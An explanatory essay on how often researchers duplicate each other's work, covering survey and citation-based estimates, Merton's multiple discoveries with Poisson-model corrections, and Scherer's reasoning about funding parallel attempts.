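# How often researchers repeat work already done, and what reduces it

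## What counts as duplicated research, and when it is waste

Duplication in research means that two or more teams do substantially the same work, whether or not they know of each other. Some duplication wastes months or years, but some is useful. A laboratory may repeat another's experiment to see whether the result holds, and a funder may set several teams on one hard problem in the hope that one succeeds. Sociologists, economists and information scientists have tried to measure how common duplication is. Their estimates range from well over half to a few in ten thousand, largely because they count different things.

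In July 2019 three neutrino physicists found a linear algebra formula that gives the size of each component of a matrix's eigenvectors (the directions that the matrix only stretches) from eigenvalues alone (the amounts of stretch). They could not find it in the literature, and neither could the mathematician Terence Tao, who joined them to write it up that August. Over the next two months readers pointed out one earlier appearance, from May 2019. Many more reports came in after a popular science article described the formula. Denton, Parke and colleagues (2019) eventually collected about 50 references containing some form of it in *Eigenvectors from eigenvalues*, the oldest from 1834, and found that people had rediscovered it independently about half a dozen times.

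Their search had failed because the formula was hard to find. Earlier authors mostly used it as a step towards something else and seldom mentioned it in a title or abstract. It had no name, and the obvious keywords are common throughout mathematics. Denton and colleagues note that in a few cases authors proved it again even though a work they cited already contained it.

### Four kinds of duplication

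The physicists' case is a late rediscovery, meaning that the result was already in print and they did not know it. The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006) describes another. Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster published a rule for choosing among forecasts in 1996, then learned that others had found the same result at least 16 times since the 1950s. The earlier papers used terms such as "Bayesian Regret", "Controlled Random Walks" and "Universal Portfolios", so a keyword search would probably have missed them.

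In simultaneous discovery, two teams reach the same result at about the same time, before either has published, so neither can look up the other's work. The sociologist Robert Merton called such results multiples and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. Some of these teams have never heard of each other, and learning about the other team may save one of them a year's work. Others are in a priority race, where each team knows that someone else is after the same result and that most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Telling these teams about each other adds nothing they don't already know.

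A study is redundant if it begins after earlier evidence has settled its question, whether or not the researchers know of that evidence. The New York Times article describes 64 clinical trials of aprotinin, a drug that surgeons used to limit bleeding. All of them asked whether patients who received it needed fewer transfusions, and all found that they did. Searching a medical database for the drug's name would have turned up the earlier trials. But ignorance doesn't fully explain such repetition. *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* (Lund, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a group of trials in which over half cited an existing systematic review, meaning a review that searches for all studies of a question by a stated method. New trials became more frequent after a review had appeared.

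Whether a question is settled also depends on the standard used. Lund and colleagues counted at least nine definitions of the point at which no further studies are needed. Aprotinin is a difficult case. Gregory Nuttall of the Mayo Clinic told the newspaper that a drug that works in one type of surgery may not work in another. The many small trials of aprotinin had repeatedly answered the question about transfusions, but a later analysis of 4,374 patients found that the drug may raise the risk of heart attack, stroke and kidney failure, which those trials could not have detected.

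A replication repeats a study on purpose to check whether its result holds. It can look just like a redundant study, but the two differ in how much doubt about the result remained when they began.

Even "the same result" is a matter of degree. Bikard, who built a database of 10,927 pairs of "twin" papers, told INSEAD Knowledge that users can set their own threshold for how alike two papers must be, based on wording, dates or how often later authors cite them together. For the same literature, a stricter threshold gives fewer twins and so a lower measured rate of duplication.

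### A rate needs a denominator

Duplication can look like a large or a small problem depending on which figure is quoted. John Martyn of Aslib, a British body for information specialists, got four figures from one survey of 647 scientists. Martyn (1964), in *Unintentional duplication of research*, reported that 22% had found something in the literature that they wished they had known when their current project began. In 14% of the projects, the late find meant duplicated work or a loss of time, money or effort. About a third of the late-found information had not been published when the project started, so a better search could have helped only about 9% of projects. Martyn then assumed that an earlier find would have saved a tenth of the cost of those projects, which gives 0.9% of spending.

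Other studies widen the range of estimates. Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974) found that more than 60% of American scientists had been scooped at least once in their careers, meaning that another scientist had published their discovery first. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) counted by project in structural biology, where teams work out the shapes of proteins. It found that 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%, were in races where two or more teams had finished the same structure before any of them published. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy compiled several such counts and added some of his own.

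| Counted per | What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Scientists whom a rival has beaten to a result at least once | over 60% | Hagstrom |
| Project | Projects that suffered an avoidable loss from a late find | about 9% | Martyn |
| Project | Protein projects in a late-stage race | 5% | Hill and Stein |
| Project | Projects that lose to a rival, estimated from Hagstrom's survey | about 2.5% | Clancy |
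| Unit of money | Research spending that an earlier find would have saved | 0.9% | Martyn |
| Published paper | Twin papers among 29.3 million biomedical papers | about 0.03% | Clancy |
| Patent application | Official disputes over who invented first | 0.02% | Clancy |

The largest figure in the table is about three thousand times the smallest, but the figures conflict less than they seem to. The career figure and the project figure could both be correct. If each project has a 2.5% chance of losing to a rival, a scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of losing at least once (1 − 0.975^40).

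The two lowest rates are low partly because of how they were measured. Bikard's method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three later papers with available full text cite them together. The patent figure covers only conflicts that reached a formal decision at the US patent office. By contrast, the much-quoted figure that 85% of medical research is wasted includes bad design and unpublished results as well as repetition.

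None of the counts includes duplicates that nobody has noticed, which Martyn compared to the hidden part of an iceberg. A field with a low average rate of duplication may also have a great deal of it on the few questions that everyone thinks matter, because important problems attract more teams. In an earlier version of Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved drew 26 citations in five years, against 17 for proteins that one team had solved alone.

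### When a second attempt is worth paying for

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), the economist F. M. Scherer worked out how many attempts at one problem a funder should pay for. He starts by assuming that every attempt costs the same and has the same probability p of success, that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that a second success adds nothing. Then n teams all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, one team gives a 30% chance of an answer, two give 51%, three 66% and four 76%. The second team adds 21 percentage points, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10.

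In general, the nth team adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of success, and it is worth funding as long as that gain, multiplied by the value of the answer, exceeds the team's cost. If the answer is worth ten times the cost of one attempt, the fourth team returns 1.03 times its cost and a fifth would return 0.72 times, so the funder should stop at four. If the answer is worth only five times the cost of an attempt, the funder should stop at two.

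With four such teams, there is a 35% chance that two or more find the answer. If they do, the funder still judged correctly, though anyone who later saw the matching papers might call the duplication waste. Published duplication alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody made a mistake.

The funder could also run the attempts one after another and stop at the first success. Four attempts in sequence give the same 76% chance for the cost of about 2.5 attempts on average, and later teams can learn from earlier failures, but the answer may take up to four times as long. Scherer concluded that parallel work is worthwhile when success would bring large benefits in every period, because those benefits are lost during any delay. Nelson (1959) had earlier argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that, in weapons development for the US Air Force, parallel projects make most sense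 when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Extra teams add much less if they all use the same method. In the extreme case the method works for everyone or for no one, and four teams have the same 30% chance of success as one. In a milder case, the shared method has a 50% chance of being sound, and each team has a 60% chance of succeeding if it is. One team still has a 30% chance, but two teams have only 42% and four have 49%, and the chance can't exceed 50% however many teams there are. Scherer expected this problem inside single organisations, where everyone tends to follow the approach that the professional leaders favour. A funder who pays for a second team should want it to try a different method.

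The formula also gives no value to any success after the first. Scherer himself relaxed this, since solutions differ in quality and the best of three will often beat the first to arrive. A bigger exception is a first result that may be wrong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Only 151 of the claims (55%) gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern, and by paper the rate was 49%. Small samples explain little of this, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. (A real but smaller effect could still slip through.)

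Where about half of claims fail, a repeat is worth a lot. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a replication would confirm it 99% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. One successful replication raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.7%. So the first replication of a doubtful claim can be well worth doing, while the fifth is close to redundant. This assumes that the repeat does not share the original's flaws, which is again a reason to vary the method. The case for repetition is weaker in pure mathematics, where readers can check a proof without repeating the discovery.

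### Three points at which to stop it

Before starting a project, researchers can guard against duplication by checking what already exists, through a systematic review or a problem list (a public list of open questions that usually records which ones have been solved). A duplicate caught at this stage wastes almost no work. But a review can only cover what people have made public, and a third of the information that researchers in Martyn's study found late had not been published when the project began.

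The remedy for duplication between ongoing projects is a register, a searchable record of studies that are planned or under way. A team that finds another team doing the same study can join it, divide the work or move to a related question. This only works if researchers reveal their plans, which they may not do if they fear another team will try to finish first.

When a team has an unpublished result, the remedy for duplication is earlier disclosure, for instance through a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In structural biology, a finished structure usually stays hidden for two to six months between its deposit in the field's shared database and its release, and a rival can spend all of that time working on the same protein. Disclosure at this stage mainly helps teams that are less far along, and saves very little work for the team that has just finished.

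All three remedies work by supplying information, so they do little to prevent redundant studies by researchers who have already read the reviews. In those cases, funders and ethics committees decide, and they can ask why another trial is needed before they approve it.

Researchers can also be too quick to drop projects for fear of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while the data show about 3%. The work they drop may then go undone for a long time. Clancy calculates that if the chance of anyone else publishing a given idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that it will still be unpublished after twenty years.

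Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals and how to detect when they do not, have to strike this balance in a young, fast-growing field. Much of their work appears first in preprints and blog posts, and a new idea may go by several names before one becomes standard, which is how the eigenvector formula got lost. They also need a fair amount of deliberate repetition, because many of their results come from experiments on one AI model and may not hold for the next.

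## Merton's lists of independent discoveries

Sociologists were collecting examples of duplicated work long before anyone tried to measure how often researchers repeat each other's work. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The best-known examples are calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace). Such lists were meant to show that once the necessary knowledge exists, several people are likely to make the same discovery.

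Merton studied 264 multiples in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he named Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the editorial writers of the London Times among the many people who had independently noticed multiples and drawn much the same conclusion from them.

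### Why Merton thought singletons were the exception

Merton thought singletons were the cases that needed explaining, whereas historians had tended to treat multiples as rare curiosities. A blog post on his work, *Classics in Historiography of Science*, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. They look that way because once a result is in print, other people close to it usually stop, and their unfinished work leaves no trace in the record. An essay in the London Review of Books says that, on this view, singletons are "forestalled multiples".

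Merton drew some of his evidence from unpublished papers. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, made many discoveries that nobody knew of when he died, and other scientists later made them again. If his notes had been lost, those later discoveries would have looked like singletons. Merton also pointed to scientists who reported dropping a nearly finished project because someone else had published first.

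Another argument rested on how scientists behave. They keep early work secret, publish prematurely to establish a claim and fight bitterly over who was first, which makes little sense unless they expect others to make the same discovery. They often deny caring about priority. Ernest Jones, Sigmund Freud's biographer, wrote that Freud was "never interested in questions of priority", but Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions when he had shown an interest. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the behaviour shows only that scientists fear being beaten. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed also feared it, and they overestimated the risk about ninefold.

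Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. Nobody knows how many investigators are enough, because lists of independent discoveries leave out everyone who tried and failed. A funder who sees two teams reach the same result and pays for only one next time may therefore get no result.

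Merton also argued that a second discovery is useful, because scientists often overlook a result when it first appears and are more likely to notice one that several people announce. Even repeated discovery can fail to draw attention, though. The eigenvector formula was rediscovered half a dozen times without becoming well known.

Merton's thesis still allowed for genius. He argued that others would eventually have made all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to do so. This explains why great scientists are involved in so many multiples.

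### When two discoveries are the same

A list of multiples is reliable only if the discoveries it groups together are really the same. The historian Thomas Kuhn disputed one of the standard entries, the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes his view that the supposed co-discoverers had found different experimental and conceptual pieces, from which the theory was put together soon afterwards.

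Whitty suggests that mathematics allows a finer comparison, because one can match individual theorems. For example, the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, were published in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. But theorems don't always match exactly. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow share the credit for a founding result about which problems are hard for computers, and Whitty describes Levin's version as only "roughly equivalent" to Cook's.

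One way to settle such cases is to fix a rule in advance. *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of several probability models that were rediscovered many times, counts a rediscovery only when someone reached the same result by the same mathematical approach. Even by this rule, almost every entry in its table was rediscovered at least twice. For example, Udny Yule described a process in 1925 that Enrico Fermi rediscovered in 1949 and two more researchers rediscovered in 1999.

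Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) shows how much the rule matters by applying a looser and a stricter standard to the same set of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases (55%), more than one person had at least described a workable mechanism or made a serious attempt to build one. Only 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. The transistor passes the looser test because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, although he probably never built one and the materials of the time would not have allowed it.

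The discoverers must also be independent, which is often harder to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. He might not have developed his method without Goodyear's work. Potter excluded such cases where he could identify them, and otherwise mostly trusted the historians.

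### Estimating the missing singletons

Merton's list can't be used to work out what share of discoveries were made independently by more than one person, because it leaves out every discovery that only one person made. This would be true even if every judgement that two discoveries were the same was correct. Clancy objects that such lists prove that several people can have the same idea but do not show how often it happens.

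The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price tried to recover the missing singletons in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of the 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and some with none. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the hands for successful discoverers. The number of hands on each apple follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, in which the share of apples with exactly k hands is

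e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where μ is the average number of hands per apple, here 1. The formula gives 184 apples with two hands, 61 with three and 15 with four, close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. It also gives 368 apples with one hand, which would be the missing singletons. On these numbers, 42% of all the discoveries that anybody made would be multiples.

Price chose a mean of 1 for convenience, but the mean can be estimated from Merton's list. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3. Merton listed 51 triplets and 179 doublets, so μ is about 0.85. The ratio of singletons to doublets is 2/μ, which gives about 420 singletons. The 264 multiples would then be 39% of all discoveries.

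Repeating the calculation with quadruplets and triplets gives a different answer. Their ratio should be μ/4, and in Merton's list it is 17/51, so μ is 1.33. That implies only about 270 singletons, with multiples making up 50% of discoveries. The table compares the list with all three versions of the model, the last two scaled to match Merton's 179 doublets.

| Discoverers | Merton's list | Mean 1 (Price) | Mean 0.85 | Mean 1.33 |
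|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | 368 | 490 | 201 |
| One | not listed | 368 | 419 | 269 |
| Two | 179 | 184 | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 61 | 51 | 80 |
| Four | 17 | 15 | 11 | 27 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The gap between 0.85 and 1.33 could be partly luck, since it depends on only 17 quadruplets. The bottom row is harder to explain by luck, because Merton found 17 discoveries with five or more discoverers, while a mean of 0.85 predicts two and even a mean of 1.33 predicts nine.

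The most likely reason is that no single mean applies to every discovery. A famous problem may attract enough people to average three successes, while an obscure one averages a fifth of a success. Most quadruplets then come from famous problems, so the mean estimated from the upper end of the list is higher than the mean estimated from the lower end. An estimate from the ratio of doublets to singletons, which nobody can observe, would be lower still. In that case, more than 420 singletons are missing, and the share of multiples is at most 39%. If the estimated mean dropped by the same amount again, to 0.38, there would be about 950 singletons and the share would be 22%. Historians have probably also missed more doublets than sextuplets, and correcting for that would lower the share further.

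Larger collections have the same long tail. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who examined the Poisson model in 1978, spent a decade searching by hand and assembled 1,434 multiples. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared his list with three others: Merton's, a set of protein structures, and one of their own. They found that all four had more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

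Li and colleagues still conclude that Merton was right about inevitability, but their data only weakly support this. They looked for highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier one, so that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, they treated those papers as candidates for a multiple. But two papers can replace the same old idea with different new ones. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the measure can also miss real multiples. If one co-discoverer's paper cites the other's, later papers that cite both make the citing paper look like a mere extension of the cited one.

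The Poisson model counts against a strong form of Merton's thesis. A mean of 0.85 implies that 43% of the discoveries within reach went unmade, and a mean of 1.33 implies 26%. For a discovery to have a 95% chance of being made, the mean would have to be about 3, and triplets would then be as common as doublets. In Merton's list they are less than a third as common. These estimates of unmade discoveries are uncertain, however, because different processes can produce the same numbers of doublets and triplets but leave different numbers of discoveries unmade.

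### Counts that start from everything published

A better way to get a rate is to count the multiples within a whole body of work. Painter and colleagues (2020) did this for evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. According to Clancy, they built a dictionary of technical words from the field's papers between 1991 and 2006. They then looked for new words in papers from 2007 to 2011 and kept those that appeared again in a later year. Of these 3,488 words, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in the year they entered the field.

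A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field, so the study measures how often two papers import the same idea at once. The 5.6% probably overstates the rate of independent discovery, because it includes cases in which one author used the new word in two papers. Clancy thinks about 2–3% is plausible, which is close to the rates for scientists' projects and for protein structures.

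Bikard (2020) identified 10,927 pairs of twin papers in the biomedical database PubMed. He looked for papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, on the assumption that those authors regard the two as sources for one finding. The pairs look like simultaneous discoveries, since their texts are similar, their dates are close and journals often printed them back to back.

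Clancy divides the pairs by all the papers in PubMed and gets 0.03%, but the true rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of those papers met the method's citation requirements. Bikard found 0.4 pairs for every 100 eligible papers if one paper in ten met them, and 3.7 if one in a hundred did. The method also depends on later authors crediting both teams, as Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge, so it misses the loser's paper when the winner gets all the credit.

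These rates are all far below the 38% to 55% that Potter found for major inventions. He suspects the gap is partly due to his choice of inventions, since important problems attract more people. His list, like Merton's, is a good guide only to famous discoveries.

### Would someone else have found it?

Merton's thesis implies that if a discoverer had given up, somebody else would have reached the same result before long. Clancy tests this by using the rate of simultaneous discovery to estimate how long that would take. If someone else has a probability q of publishing an idea in any given year, the chance that it is still unpublished after t years is (1 − q)^t. With q at 2–3%, this formula gives Clancy's 54–67% chance that an idea is still unpublished after 20 years, and the median wait is between 23 and 34 years. With q at 10%, which might be realistic for an important idea, the chance falls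 to 12% and the median wait is under seven years.

Even the lower rates may be too high. They describe the risk over a whole project, and if a project takes two years instead of one, the share unfound after 20 years rises to 74–82%. The calculation also assumes that q stays constant, but an idea may become easier to find as related knowledge grows, or harder as the field moves on.

Giving every idea the same q also understates how many stay unfound. Suppose q averages 2.5% a year, but a fifth of ideas have a 10% chance and the rest have about 0.6%. Then 73% of ideas are still unfound after 20 years, against 60% if all had the average rate. The extra attention that important ideas get makes them more likely to be found, but it doesn't help the rest.

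Patents give a rough check on these figures, because an examiner must reject an application if an earlier patent already covers the invention. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, and found that examiners had used about 14% of them to reject an application filed between 2008 and 2017. Many applicants can overcome a rejection by narrowing their claims. Allowing for that, Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of patented inventions are invented again in a later decade. At that rate, 85% would not be invented again within 20 years. The 8% estimate could be too low, because inventors who search the records and find an existing patent never apply. It could also be too high, because some applicants knew of the earlier patent and were trying to adapt it.

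Once a discovery is public, almost nobody sets out to make it again, so the best test of independent discovery would be two scientific communities that cannot read each other's work. The First World War nearly created this situation. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. They translated paper titles into English and measured how closely each one resembled the most similar titles from either side. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to those from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. During the war, the two sides' papers became less similar every year. This decline stopped after the war, but the similarity never fully recovered.

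If the state of knowledge alone determined what researchers did next, the two sides should have kept working on similar topics. But titles show only topics, not findings, and the war gave each side new problems to solve. The study is better evidence that research agendas depend on contact than that particular discoveries would have been missed.

The Cold War lasted longer, and its effects on mathematics are easier to see. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas of mathematics in Moscow that American mathematicians hardly worked on. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply after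 the isolation ended.

Some major results appeared on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Cook and Levin's theorem is one example. Another is a theorem about the greatest flow a network can carry, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported at the RAND Corporation in 1954. Whitty notes that Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in a 1956 thesis in Bratislava. The separation was never complete, so such cases don't prove that important results always have a second discoverer. But they fit Clancy's view that the main trunk of knowledge would grow back if cut, while many of the branches and twigs would not.

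On this view, the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes such discoveries, electrical induction among them, and multiples are common across the list. He calls this evidence weak, since he did not separate those discoveries from the ones that everybody knew would matter.

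## Two surveys that asked scientists

Published papers don't show how much work scientists abandon when someone else publishes first, or how many months they spend on work already in print. To find out, two researchers in the 1960s asked scientists directly. Martyn questioned 647 British scientists about literature they had found too late, and the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American academics how often a rival had published before them.

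### What Martyn's scientists found too late

Martyn was responding to a letter in New Scientist that put the rate of duplicated research at about 10%. His sample included chemists, physicists, biologists, psychologists and mathematicians in industry, universities and government. He asked whether, in their current research, they had come across anything in the literature "which you wish you had had at the beginning of your project". Of the 647 scientists, 144 (22%) said yes. Many had found more than one such item, and together they reported 245.

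| Effect of the late-found information | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that their research duplicated other work | 43 | 18% |
| Would have led them to plan the whole project differently | 36 | 15% |
| Did lead them to change their plan | 60 | 24% |
| Would have saved time, money or work | 106 | 43% |

These were not vague regrets. The scientists could usually give an exact reference, and they always remembered how they had found the information.

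Only 43 of the 245 finds revealed plain duplication. Even if each came from a different project, they affected only 6.6% of projects. Martyn nevertheless opened his article by saying the true rate was "more than double" the letter's 10%, which is right only if every late find counts as duplication. Others repeated the mistake. Garfield wrote in *Citation Searches Can Be Powerful Tools In Combating Redundant Publication* (1993) that 25% of Martyn's scientists had reported unwitting duplication, nearly four times the 6.6% maximum.

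### From late finds to £6 million

Martyn could not estimate the monetary value of a change of plan, so he based his estimate of 0.9% of spending on only the first and last rows of the table. The finds in those rows came from 88 projects, or 14%. He reduced this share to 9% because about one-third of the information was still unpublished when the projects started. He then assumed a saving of 10% on each project, which gave the 0.9%.

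The United Kingdom spent about £640 million on research and development in 1962, so the loss was about £6 million. That was equal to the annual cost of 750 scientists, at £8,000 each including supporting services. Martyn wondered whether half as many librarians and information specialists could have prevented most of the loss.

The step from 14% to 9% is questionable because Martyn applied the one-third to projects, although it refers to pieces of information. The 88 projects had 149 late finds between them. A project with two finds could have avoided some loss even if only one of them was in print at the start. If each find independently had a one-in-three chance of being unpublished, there was an 8-in-9 chance that at least one of the two was available. The share of projects with something useful already in print was therefore probably between 9% and 14%.

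But scientists may fail to find a published paper. Glass and Norwood, in *How Scientists Actually Learn of Work Important to Them*, had earlier asked 50 scientists how they first learned of 346 works crucial to a recent paper of their own. Casual conversation accounted for 23% and journals they regularly scanned for 22%. Abstracting services, which publish summaries of new papers, accounted for 5%, and indexing services for only 1%. Scientists who relied this heavily on colleagues and familiar journals could easily miss a paper from another field. Martyn's "avoidable" losses include cases where an ordinary search might not have found the paper.

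The unpublished third matters most for choosing a remedy, because a better search at the start of the project could not have found it. Some of it was already awaiting publication, so its authors could have shared it privately or released it earlier. Some may also have come out soon after the project started, and a second search a few months later would then have saved part of the work.

Martyn had no data to support the 10% saving. He thought it might be too high for finds that would only have saved some time, and almost certainly too low for duplicated work, where the loss could approach 100%. The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the 43 duplicates came from 43 separate projects, that two-thirds of them were avoidable, and that the other 45 projects lost 10%, as Martyn supposed.

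| Share of a project's cost lost when it duplicates other work | Share of all spending lost | Loss in 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Martyn's assumption) | 0.9% | £6 million |
| 50% | 2.7% | £17 million |
| 100% | 4.9% | £31 million |

The last row is too pessimistic, because a scientist who discovers the duplication halfway through can stop, and an independent confirmation has some value. But Martyn left out the 8% of projects in which late information only affected the plan. Including them at the same 10% would raise his estimate from £6 million to about £9 million. He thought the true figure could easily be double his own.

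Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. The £640 million paid for development as well as research, but Martyn had questioned research scientists. He also treated cheap and expensive projects alike, and did not explain how Aslib chose the 647 people. A loss of between 1% and 5% of spending fits his data better than a figure as precise as 0.9%.

### What Hagstrom's academics said about rivals

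Hagstrom sent his questionnaire in 1966 to a random sample of mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities that offered graduate degrees. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) reports 1,947 respondents and a response rate of 89%. According to Clancy, 63% said another scientist had "anticipated" them at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once.

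Scientists who published a lot were more likely to have lost a race, as one would expect, because each paper is another chance to lose one. Highly cited scientists were also more likely to have lost a race, and Clancy notes that this remained true after Hagstrom accounted for how much they published.

The 16% figure for scientists who had lost more than once is surprisingly low. If 63% had lost at least once and all scientists ran the same risk, about 26% should have lost more than once. Differences between scientists should make the figure even higher, because the same prolific, highly cited people would lose repeatedly. Respondents may have forgotten some earlier losses. They may also have moved to less competitive topics after their first loss, since Hagstrom found in *Competition in Science* that competition led scientists to change specialty.

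The most useful question for estimating a rate per project was "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" One of the five answers was that it had already happened, and 1.2% of respondents chose it. That is only about 23 people, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.7% to 1.7%.

Clancy converts this into a risk per project by assuming that respondents were halfway through their projects on average and that the risk was constant throughout. On those assumptions, they had faced half the total risk, so the risk over a whole project was about twice 1.2%, or roughly 2.5%.

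People questioned at a random moment will be about halfway through a project on average, but the risk may not be constant throughout. If it all fell in the last quarter, most respondents would not have reached that stage, and the same 1.2% would imply a risk of nearly 10% per project. If it all fell in the first quarter, the risk would be only 1.4%.

The 1.2% may also be too low because scientists who gave up a project after others beat them to the result would no longer have counted it as current research. But "current research" can cover several projects, and for a scientist with three, a 2.5% risk overall would be about 0.8% for each.

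The career figure provides a rough check. It fits a risk of 2.5% per project if scientists complete about 40 projects each, a risk of 10% if they complete about ten, and a risk of 0.8% if they complete more than 120. Forty is the most believable number for an established academic who publishes two or three papers a year, so Clancy's 2.5% is a reasonable estimate even though his assumptions are crude.

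### Why the two surveys agree

Both surveys asked about current work, but Martyn's 22% is about 18 times Hagstrom's 1.2%, mostly because their questions differed. Martyn counted anything useful that scientists had found late, however old it was, while Hagstrom counted only cases in which someone else had reached the result first.

If only duplicated work is counted, Martyn's figure falls to at most 6.6% of projects. Many of those duplicates must have been in print before the project started. If a third were published later, as was true of Martyn's late-found information in general, then at most 2.2% of projects duplicated work published while they were under way. This is the closest match to Hagstrom's 1.2%. The remaining difference is small, given that the two surveys covered different countries and one included scientists in industry.

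On these figures, scientists repeated work that was already in print when they started about twice as often as work that came out during the project. Better searching could have prevented more duplication than earlier publication could, at least in Britain in the early 1960s. The comparison rests on only 43 cases, though, and assumes that duplicated work was no more likely to be unpublished at the start of a project than other work the scientists found late.

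Martyn's scientists were also partway through their projects, so his figures need the same correction as Hagstrom's. If scientists make late finds at a steady rate, the share of projects with an avoidable loss would rise from 9% to about 17% by the time the projects finished. The correction would be larger if scientists read little until they write up their results, because they would then make most of their late finds at the end.

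### Later surveys

No later survey appears to have repeated Martyn's question, including any from 2020 to 2026. Martyn returned to the subject in *Literature searching habits and attitudes of research scientists* (1987), but in 1993 Garfield was still relying on the 1964 survey.

A survey in 1998 repeated Hagstrom's question about current research, and Hong and Walsh compared the answers from experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists with those from 1966. The share who were at least slightly concerned that a rival would beat them had risen from 64% to 74%. Nearly all of the increase came from biologists, whose share rose from 63% to 81%, while the share of physicists hardly changed. But Hong and Walsh combined the scientists who had already lost a race with those who were very concerned about losing one, so they give no later figure to compare with the 1.2%. Greater concern does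 not show that scientists were losing more often, especially as structural biologists greatly overestimate that risk.

The two samples also differ. The 1998 survey drew its names from the directories of professional societies and had a response rate of 51%, and Hong and Walsh could use only 202 of the respondents. Even so, the change in secrecy is too large to dismiss. In 1966, 51% of scientists in these fields felt safe discussing their current work with everyone else doing similar research. In 1998 only 28% did, and only 13% of biologists. In the later survey, each step up the scale of concern about rivals was associated with roughly double the odds of being more secretive. A single survey can't establish that the concern causes the secrecy, but if it does, scientists who fear duplication are withholding information that would help others avoid it.

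*The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) quotes Hagstrom as arguing that independent discoveries help new results become part of accepted knowledge, much as Merton had said, and that the benefits of competition outweigh the harm. The 51 American scientists in the paper's focus groups had more to say about the harm, including colleagues who withheld methods or tried to stop others from using their work.

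More recent surveys have asked narrower questions. *Registered report*, a 2023 survey of psychologists, covered preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before a study begins. Nine respondents, or 4.7% of those who had preregistered a study, said someone had scooped them, while 37% of those who had never preregistered one were afraid of being scooped. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, in which about 2% of respondents said they had lost priority or their choice of journal because they posted a preprint. Neither figure is a rate per project, so they can't show whether duplication has become more common since the 1960s.

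### What scientists can't report

Scientists can't report duplication they never noticed. Some authors proved the eigenvector formula again after citing a work that already contained it. If they never realised this, they would have answered no in both Martyn's and Hagstrom's surveys. Neither survey provides a way to estimate how many such cases there were.

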